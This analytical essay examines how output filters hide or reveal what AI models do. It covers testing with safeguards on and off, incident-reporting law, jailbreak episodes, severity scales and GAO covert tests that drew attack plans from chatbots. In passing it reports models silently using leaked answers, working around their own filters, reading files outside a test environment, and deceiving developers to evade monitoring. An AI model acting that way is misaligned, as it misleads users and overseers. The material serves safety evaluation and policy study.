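These choices mostly suit their purposes. A hacking filter would make a test of hacking ability nearly worthless. Prompt injection threatens ordinary customers, so the public product is the right thing to attack. OpenAI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's production safeguards when it measured how often the model pursued forbidden targets, because it wanted to know what the model itself would do.

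The card's model names are a weak point because they don't consistently show which filters were on. "Fable 5.1" means the model with its filters off in the tests of harmful requests, but with its blocking filters on in the prompt injection tests. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but in the fallback audit it ran with every filter except the one for cybersecurity. Each part of the card explains its own usage, but someone who copies a number into a comparison table may leave out the explanation.

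Even "Fable 5.1 with its filters on" refers to several systems, because the fallback model that handles flagged requests varies by benchmark. On two benchmarks, covering office documents and legal work, Anthropic sent requests flagged for biology to Opus 5 and those flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, much as its consumer products do. Toolathlon used only Opus 4.8 as a fallback, while two healthcare benchmarks and the tests with teams of agents used only Opus 5. These differences probably matter little where the filters seldom fire, but they make it harder to compare Fable 5.1's results across benchmarks.

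Anthropic's November product page could mislead readers in a different way. Its comparison table has a column for Fable 5.2, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores in that column belong to Mythos 5.2. Labels in the cells show this, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the public can use a model that scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test. In most Claude apps, flagged hacking requests actually go to Opus 4.8.

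Testing only the bare model would also mislead people, as Xin and colleagues argue about earlier research on bypasses. Results for the bare model and the filtered product are most useful together, because they show how much of the safety depends on the filter. If the model alone answers 20% of a set of requests harmfully and the product delivers harmful answers to 0.2%, the filter misses 1% of the harmful answers (0.2 ÷ 20).

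### Who may test with the filters off

Anthropic can run both kinds of test, but outside evaluators need permission. The September card describes evaluators who test versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". But its prompt injection section adds a condition: "External evaluations must now be run with our blocking classifiers enabled." Taken literally, an outside group could receive a model without harmlessness training and still be unable to read its answers on subjects the filters cover.

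Testing with filters on takes more requests, even when the testers aren't studying the filters. In its first programming test, Gray Swan had to send about 20 requests for every answer it got from Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic gives security as the reason, and the concern is serious. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use the unfiltered model to hack, and outside groups may protect their accounts less well than the developer does. The usual remedies are to vet the evaluators, limit what they can run and have them work on the developer's own systems. All of these take the developer's time and make the evaluators less independent.

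Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the cybersecurity incidents it recently disclosed. They also caught its new model using a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic rates as low severity. Both findings came from the kind of technical work that triggers a hacking filter. If the filter sends that work to an older model, evaluators are less likely to see the newer one do something unexpected.

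Under the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Requiring filters to stay on in all outside tests seems to conflict with this, unless some evaluators are exempt.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires less. Large developers must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they need not provide an unfiltered model. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both sets of rules.

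OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy rather than a law, calls for one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards are good enough. Having separate reports makes it harder to present a model as harmless when a filter is blocking its harmful outputs, though OpenAI still writes both.

### What outsiders can find without special access

Outsiders have sometimes worked out what a filter was doing. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, the outside benchmark group BridgeBench reran its tests and showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A tester using the public product can establish fairly well that tasks are being passed to another model, because the handovers leave evidence. The claim that the weights were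 the same is more of an inference, since nobody outside the company can inspect them.

Outsiders can also study any flaw that the filters don't cover. Fable's strictest filters cover only a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, and most bad behaviour falls outside them. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks where the solution had been left in the files. In 70.1% of cases, the model used the leaked answer without telling the user. Filters of the kind described earlier aren't designed to stop this, so a customer could run a similar test on Fable.

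Anyone with API access can also remove the consumer site's system prompt, and the effect can be large. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 94% of them with the prompt and 60% without it. The margins of error are wide, at 7 and 14 points respectively, but an outside researcher could probably detect a difference that big without the company's help, unless other production safeguards interfered.

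Flaws are much harder to find in subjects the filter covers. Suppose a filter flags 98% of the requests in a test about biological weapons and the product delivers no harmful answers. The bound given earlier then puts *p* anywhere between 0% and 98%, a range too wide to be useful. A researcher could look for a way past the filter and study what the model writes, but the answers that get through may not be typical of those that are blocked. Approved customers can use Mythos with some filters relaxed, though Anthropic describes those programmes as for organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical work, not for auditors.

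Account limits can make the problem worse, because a careful safety test looks a lot like an attack. Suppose model A's operator closes any account after 50 flagged requests. The filter flags about one request in five, so a tester can send roughly 250 before losing access. At a delivered rate of 0.2%, the tester has about a 39% chance of having seen at least one harmful answer by then. Most testers would report finding nothing, although the model wrote about 50 harmful answers during the test.

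For flaws of this kind, the public depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic has tried an unusual check on its own reporting. It gave Mythos 5, its previous model, access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment chapter was fair. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid". Its reservations were about omissions, including some known gaps in Anthropic's main audit and two further incidents seen by outside partners. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed third-party approval to describe those incidents. The check could catch a careless omission, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own product, and outsiders can't see the discussions it read.

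## How filters change incident records

Most regulators, journalists and customers never test an AI model themselves. They judge it by complaints, lawsuits, news stories and public incident databases. Harmful outputs that get past an output filter can become public this way, but blocked ones appear only in the operator's logs, if it keeps any.

### The same count from a worse model

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year. The model writes something harmful in 1% of them, and the filter misses 1% of those outputs. The next year, a new model writes something harmful in 2% of conversations, but a better filter misses only 0.5% of the harmful outputs.

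| | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1% | 2% |
| *m* | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful outputs written | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Blocked, known only to the operator | 99,000 | 199,000 |
| Delivered, and visible to the public | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A regulator who counted incidents would conclude that nothing had changed. That is true for the product's users, but the new model depends twice as heavily on its filter. If the filter failed for a day, the old model would deliver about 270 harmful outputs and the new one about 550, compared with about three on a normal day with either model. The regulator might also approve the new model for a use without the filter, believing it to be no riskier than the old one.

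Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of a model's harmful outputs. Suppose 90,000 of the first model's harmful outputs are crude and 10,000 are subtle, and the filter misses 0.5% of the crude ones and 5.5% of the subtle ones. The public then sees 450 crude outputs and 550 subtle ones. Someone studying those incidents would think most of the model's harmful outputs were subtle, when 90% were crude.

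### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google's new Photos app had tagged pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the tag "for the time being", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). An executive promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

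Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it* summarises the magazine Wired's 2018 test of the app. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" still worked. A search for "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people. Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

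The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, and this time no baboons or orangutans either. Google seems to have widened the block between the two tests. A spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had a similar gap.

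The block guarantees the app will never repeat the original mistake, whatever the underlying classifier would do. In the terms used earlier, *m* is zero for this label, so delivered harm is zero for any value of *p*. Eight years without another such incident is therefore no evidence that the classifier improved.

The tests don't show whether the classifier improved, so PetaPixel goes too far in writing that Google "has not fixed anything". Google's stated reason would make sense even if the classifier now made this mistake only once in ten million photographs, because finding pictures of gorillas is of little use to most people and a single repeat would be very damaging.

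Products without the block give somewhat better evidence. The image labelling service that Google sells to other companies could still recognise gorillas in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas*. So Google had working gorilla recognition and had chosen not to use it in Photos. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, later tested the same service on cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough for the service to label it an animal instead of a human, according to Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Google called the main example unacceptable.

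The test suggests that a closely related flaw had survived in at least one Google product, although the test images were cartoons rather than photographs and the labelling service may not share a classifier with the Photos app. Kayser-Bril adds that nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit.

The same article describes another fix to the output. Google's service had labelled a thermometer "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it, and "tool" when the researchers lightened the hand. Google responded by showing the "gun" label only when the software's confidence was high. This should make the offensive error rarer, but as with the gorilla label, outsiders can't tell from the lack of new examples whether skin colour still affects the classifier's results.

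Journalists could find the block on the label "gorilla" because it removed every correct label along with the wrong ones. Anyone could detect it by testing a picture of a gorilla. If the filter had suppressed the label only on photographs of people, that test would not have revealed it.

Public databases don't handle this kind of repair well. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with a May 2023 entry titled *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias*. As far as is known, the app had not mislabelled anyone that month. The entry describes harm from 2015 and appeared because a newspaper had run a test.

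### Evidence that exists because of a filter

A classifier that scores every message produces a dated record of what its operator could have known, even if it never blocks anything. Such a record is now part of a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

According to the *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for the family, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. It scored 181 of them at over 50% confidence and 23 at over 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it had the means to and used them to block requests for copyrighted text.

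If those figures are right, a rule that alerted a human reviewer at 90% confidence would have triggered 23 times. But the complaint says that the last image Raine sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0%. A filter that judged each item separately would have let that image through at any threshold. The rising number of flags was the warning sign, and OpenAI could have noticed it only by keeping the scores and comparing them over time.

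The complaint says the system scored the messages as Raine sent them. However, OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier as a public service, so someone could have scored the messages later. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's tools could detect, but not what the company had on file at the time.

A hard stop also may not be the right response to someone in distress, who may then have nobody to talk to. According to guidance quoted in the complaint, OpenAI told the model in 2024 not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI did this to keep people engaged. Their allegation about the flags doesn't depend on whether a hard stop is right, since OpenAI could also have sent the flagged messages to a person.

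OpenAI first responded publicly on the day of the lawsuit, in a blog post that the complaint quotes. The company said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. According to Fortune (2025), the company also credited GPT-5 there, released that month, with progress on flattery and emotional reliance. In its November court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

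The two sides' counts are compatible, because a system can flag 377 messages while the chatbot recommends help over 100 times. Neither count shows what caused the death. Both counts depend on the chat history, and according to the complaint, the parents learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched their son's devices.

The allegation remains unproven. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined Raine's case with a dozen others for joint handling (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

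### Thirty days of traffic

Operators often lack complete records of their own because many business customers negotiate contracts that bar the AI company from keeping their data. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that ended this option for its strongest models and requires 30-day retention of both requests and answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) notes that the rule overrides existing zero-retention agreements, allows no opt-out, and covers customers who reach the models through other companies' platforms.

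Anthropic says the data it keeps should help expose new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests, and should also help reduce false positives. A company can't learn that it blocked a harmless request if it has deleted the request. Anthropic also says that it won't train new models on the data, that it logs all human access, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

The rule gives Anthropic a fuller view of blocked attempts but gives outsiders nothing directly. Forrester notes that Anthropic, not its customers, sets the safeguard's scope and sensitivity. Thirty days is also too short for some purposes. The flags in the Raine complaint built up over more than four months, so a reviewer with only the latest month would have found many flags but missed most of the increase. Six months after an attack, an investigator would usually find the traffic gone unless Anthropic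 had already noticed something and kept it.

Keeping records longer would help investigators, but it would also expose more confidential business data to theft or misuse. Companies could reduce that risk by keeping the scores and dates longer than the text. The weekly number of flags on Adam Raine's messages would have shown the trend even if the company had deleted the text.

### What companies must report

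The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system's failure or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track such incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice, which explains how signatories can comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report. These deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

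California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines four categories of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. These three are death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

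Applied to the events that matter here, the definitions give these results:

| Event | EU serious incident? | California critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a harmful output | No | No |
| A harmful output gets past the filter, but nobody is hurt | Usually no | No |
| A harmful output gets through and contributes to one person's death | Yes, if it led to the death | Usually no |
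| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, with no harm | Usually no | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Under either law, a blocked output is not a reportable incident, however dangerous it was, and neither is a safeguard failure that hurts nobody. The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, the month Anthropic suspended Fable 5, would not have met either definition on its own. In the worked example, a developer would not have to report any of the 199,000 blocked outputs, and might not have to report most of the 1,000 that got through.

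The third row shows an odd result for California, where Raine lived. A death like his could be a serious incident in the EU if ChatGPT contributed to it, but this California law would not usually require a report because one death falls far short of its threshold for catastrophe.

California's fourth category comes closer than any other provision in either law to requiring reports of near misses. It could in principle cover a model that works around its own filters, which Anthropic found Fable 5.1 occasionally doing when it monitored the model. Anthropic interprets those cases as attempts to finish the user's task, so it would presumably say they don't meet the legal test. The developer is the first to make that judgement and uses logs that only it has.

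Under the Code of Practice, a signatory's report on a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A regulator could learn a lot from this about how an accident developed. But the duty begins only once a serious incident has happened, so it gives no early warning.

### How aviation counts near misses

Under the international rules for investigating air accidents, a "serious incident" is an event in which an accident was highly probable but did not occur. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase only for events that have caused harm.

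A crash in December 1974 showed why near misses should be collected. A TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. An AI company that sees a dangerous pattern in its blocked outputs and tells nobody leaves other developers in TWA's position, since their models may have the same flaw and a weaker filter.

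The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes what they describe. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. People are more willing to report a mistake to NASA because it can't punish them.

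Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Filter logs don't have this weakness, since software records every block automatically. They are closer to the flight recorder data that many US airlines analyse for unsafe manoeuvres, such as landing approaches that are too fast. Airlines share aggregate results with the regulator, under rules that limit the data's use for punishment.

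Most blocks would not qualify as near misses. A filter that stops a chemistry student's homework question, for example, has not prevented any harm. Aviation has the same problem with collision warnings, which often sound when two aircraft are in little danger. US rules deal with this by requiring operators to immediately report certain warnings if obeying them was necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision. An equivalent rule for AI might cover blocked outputs that an expert reviewer judged complete enough to cause serious harm, and outputs that only the last safeguard stopped.

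### What a published count of blocks could show

No major developer appears to publish a regular count of the outputs its filters block. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many reports they send to the US clearing house for child abuse material. Those figures are evidence of enforcement, but they can't be used to count harmful requests, because one account may have sent a single request or thousands.

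At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, which is the closest thing to an incident record for the model. The figure includes an undisclosed number of harmless requests, so it reflects the inconvenience to customers more than the model's behaviour.

A raw count can even move in the wrong direction. In the worked example, suppose the first filter also blocks 2% of harmless conversations and the better one blocks only 0.5%:

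| | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs blocked | 99,000 | 199,000 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 198,000 | 49,000 |
| Total blocks | 297,000 | 248,000 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 33% | 80% |

Total blocks fall by about a sixth even though the model writes twice as many harmful outputs. A regulator with both counts would see incidents stay level and blocks improve. This could easily happen with real products. For example, the sharp drop in biology fallbacks after Anthropic revised its classifier is not evidence of how the model itself behaves.

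One more number would correct the error. If *B* is the number of blocks, *c* the share of them that were correct and *N* the number of conversations, then

*p* ≥ *B* × *c* / *N*

For the first model this gives 297,000 × 33% ÷ 10 million, or about 1%, and for the next about 2%. An auditor could estimate *c* from a random sample of 400 blocks, which would usually come within five percentage points of it. Like any use of filter logs, the method works only where the model finished its answer before the filter acted.

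Even a correct estimate of *p* depends on the traffic as well as the model. One attacker who sends 50,000 requests could raise it by half a percentage point, and closing that account would lower it again without changing the model's weights. Auditors could limit this effect by counting accounts as well as outputs, or by sending both models the same sample of past requests with the filters off.

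## What comes out when a filter is bypassed or removed

The number of blocked outputs shows how much harmful text a filter is holding back. When the filter fails, the amount that gets out depends on what other defences are in place and whether they fail at the same time.

### When two defences fail together

The refusals a model learned in safety training and a filter that checks its answers are usually among a commercial chatbot's defences against dangerous requests. Suppose attackers send 100,000 harmful requests and the model answers 5,000 of them. In a separate test on harmful answers to all 100,000 requests, the filter misses 4,000, or 4%. If the two defences fail independently, the filter also misses 4% of the 5,000 answers the model actually writes, so 200 reach the attackers.

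Now suppose 3,000 of the requests use a trick that defeats both defences. Of the other 97,000, 2,000 get past the refusals and 1,000 get past the filter, including about 20 that get past both by chance. Attackers then receive about 3,020 harmful answers, 15 times as many as before, although each defence has the same failure rate when tested alone.

In general,

P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(filter fails, given that the refusal failed)

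The last term, the miss rate *m* for the answers the model actually gives, is 4% in the first case and about 60% in the second. A developer can measure it only by attacking both defences together.

Defences are unlikely to fail independently, because attackers keep changing a request until it gets past all of them. Similar defences also tend to share weaknesses, as Wong and colleagues' language-model judges did.

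Some layers of defense act only after a filter has been bypassed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a plan in which safeguards would keep most bypasses narrow and make broad ones require substantial resources, and monitoring would find successful attacks and shut them down.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. SecurityWeek reported that independent testers had found no critical bypass, but that Anthropic expected criminals to keep looking for one because Mythos-level skills would be so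 valuable to them.

On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, announced "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within a few hours, the team could get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the bypass sometimes also worked when the model used tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

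By then, a few hours was a roughly normal time for the institute to bypass a model's safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the institute had bypassed every leading system it tested, taking about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and Computer Weekly describes the same trend across several generations of models. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted, so the improvement seems to come from work on safeguards rather than from smarter models. The Fable result is consistent with this. The safeguards slowed expert attackers and limited what they got, but "no universal bypass" meant only that testing had not found one so far.

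#### The directive of 12 June

The report that alarmed Washington came from Amazon, whose researchers also had access to Fable. According to a Wall Street Journal story cited by SiliconANGLE, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that the researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks".

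On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, which SiliconANGLE attributes to the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

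The two sides disagree about what led up to this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thinks a finding is minor may well decline to withdraw a product over it.

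The suspension mostly affected people who had nothing to do with hacking. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK lost access overnight.

#### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing special. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could match Fable's demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic added that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

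The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best public case for the government's side. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous to release, so if people could easily get past the safeguards, the public product would carry much the same danger. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, helps explain official nervousness. A Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive government computer systems during a joint exercise with US intelligence agencies. The report doesn't connect this to the directive.

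Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they couldn't have gotten from a small, widely available model. The comparison is weaker evidence that the bypass itself was harmless, because the first output someone gets with a technique may not be the most dangerous one it can produce. The model behind Fable's filter wrote working Firefox exploits in most of Anthropic's tests, so a bypass that exposed more of that ability would have been a serious problem.

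Anthropic says that this bypass exposed no Mythos-level skill and reached only material the filter blocks as a safety margin. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. That would be useful independent support, but the account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding was minor, and the government had a reasonable question about what else might follow from it.

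#### What the repair changed

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 presumably came back first because officials knew who would be using it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

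The fix was a new classifier for the reported technique, and Anthropic did not mention any change to the weights. In the terms used earlier, *m* decreased for that one technique, false positives increased, and *p* did not change. Anyone who found a different way past the filter would be using the same model as before.

Leaving the weights alone was defensible, since retraining would also have taken the skill away from Mythos's approved users. Anthropic later decided that its filter had been too strict about this, and it now allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Part of what the Amazon report described is therefore close to what Anthropic now permits, although the filters are still meant to block exploits.

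The episode also showed a drawback of relying on containment. The model still had the skill officials feared, and nobody could remove it over a weekend. Once officials stopped trusting the filter, the quickest safe response was to withdraw the whole product, including harmless uses such as help with biology homework.

### Rating how bad a bypass is

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe a bypass. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

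The score comes from adding up four ratings:

| Rating | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Anything that other available tools can already do | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets or techniques |
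| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort a working attack takes once the attacker knows the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for instance, no fix is available soon or a single output is alarming enough by itself.

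Anthropic illustrates the first rating with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same bypass today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding would presumably also be CJS-0, since weaker models gave the same results. Asking whether a bypass reached anything that other models couldn't is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, and it would have given both sides in June a specific question to argue about.

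However, the scale measures danger relative to whatever else is available, so a bypass's severity score falls whenever a rival releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers in general are then better equipped. The discoverability rating can also understate the danger of a bypass that only a trusted researcher is known to have found, because someone else may have found it and told nobody.

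A severity score rates the technique and the output it obtained. It doesn't measure how often the underlying model would produce such output. A developer could bring a series of CJS-3 findings down to CJS-0 by improving the filter without changing the model.

### Four chatbots in a covert government test

The outputs in the Fable dispute may have been harmless. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sought harmful ones in covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes the tests, is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November.

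GAO chose the four most used chatbots and randomly assigned two to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The published results call the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product did what. A ranking would be meaningless even with the names, because GAO assigned the scenarios at random and tested each product only once.

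All four platforms at first refused requests, removed content or suspended an account. The investigators got past these defences with techniques that GAO calls common. It took them less than 12 hours on each platform to obtain information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

The investigators then checked the plans with experts, looked into materials and visited suggested places, but didn't build anything. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the plans had errors, such as a proposed date on which the chosen convention centre had no event. GAO said it couldn't verify every step and acknowledged that the information wasn't new. But the chatbots assembled it faster, in hours rather than weeks or months.

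#### Passing almost every answer

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar conversation with a company he did not name. The company had classed a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO still got what it was after.

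Both sides can be right because they count different things. If each response independently has a 0.9% chance of being bad, someone who sends ten messages has about a 9% chance of getting at least one bad response, and someone who sends 325 has about a 95% chance. A rate per answer is therefore a fairly good guide to what a typical user will see, but a poor one for a determined user. It also misses harm that builds up over a conversation in which each answer looks acceptable, as with the hacking tasks that testers split into parts.

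Brinsa argues that layers help only if they check different things. If the model and the filter both rely on the same evidence about a request, an attacker who controls that evidence can defeat both at once. The chance that both fail is then not the product of their separate failure rates. GAO's results are consistent with this, since refusals and removals together did not provide an adequate defence on any of the four platforms. But GAO tested finished products, so its results can't show whether the model's refusals and the filter failed for the same reason.

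Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had the plans. One company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault.

The companies objected that their products have improved since the spring, which may be true. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that it applies separate moderation policies to paid accounts in the United States, so GAO's result for Grok may not hold for other users.

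GAO found that each of the four underlying models would write a harmful plan under at least some conditions. Its investigators chose prompts to get past the safeguards, so the tests don't show how often the models would do this for other users.

### Filters that users can leave behind

A bypass shows that the flaw is still there but not how large it is. Without a filter, anyone can measure *p* directly. Companies have made this possible several times, mostly by publishing their models' weights.

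#### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to download. It came with a safety checker, an output filter that replaced any finished picture that looked too much like one of a fixed set of concepts with a black image.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) identified the 17 concepts the filter checked for, which the developers had published only in coded form. The filter targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore, so it addressed only part of the problem even when it was on.

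The checker was a separate component that ran on the user's own computer. Anyone could run the model without it, and many popular versions left it out. Doing so took no trickery, so calling it a bypass would overstate how much protection the checker gave.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues measured what the model produced without a filter. They gave it about 4,700 prompts that real users had written and that tended to produce disturbing pictures, though many did not ask for them openly. About 39% of the images were inappropriate by the researchers' definition, which covered violence, hate and self-harm as well as nudity. The prompts were far from typical, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use, but it does show that the checker had changed nothing in the model.

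Stability AI went further with version 2.0 in November 2022, removing most sexual content from the pictures it trained the model on. Users couldn't detach this safeguard. Many complained that the new model drew people worse, and within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter on the data. The complaints illustrate why a detachable filter is attractive to a developer. Users who don't want the filter can remove it and lose nothing, which also means that it gives no protection against them.

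#### DeepSeek R1 on its own website and elsewhere

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 as a free app and as downloadable weights. Chinese rules require chatbots to avoid certain political topics, and people outside China wanted to know whether this censorship was built into the model itself.

Users of DeepSeek's app could see an output filter working. The chatbot would begin to answer a question about, say, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and then a polite refusal would replace the text. The model had evidently generated text that another program then removed. When Wired ran R1 outside DeepSeek's own service that month, this kind of deletion no longer occurred.

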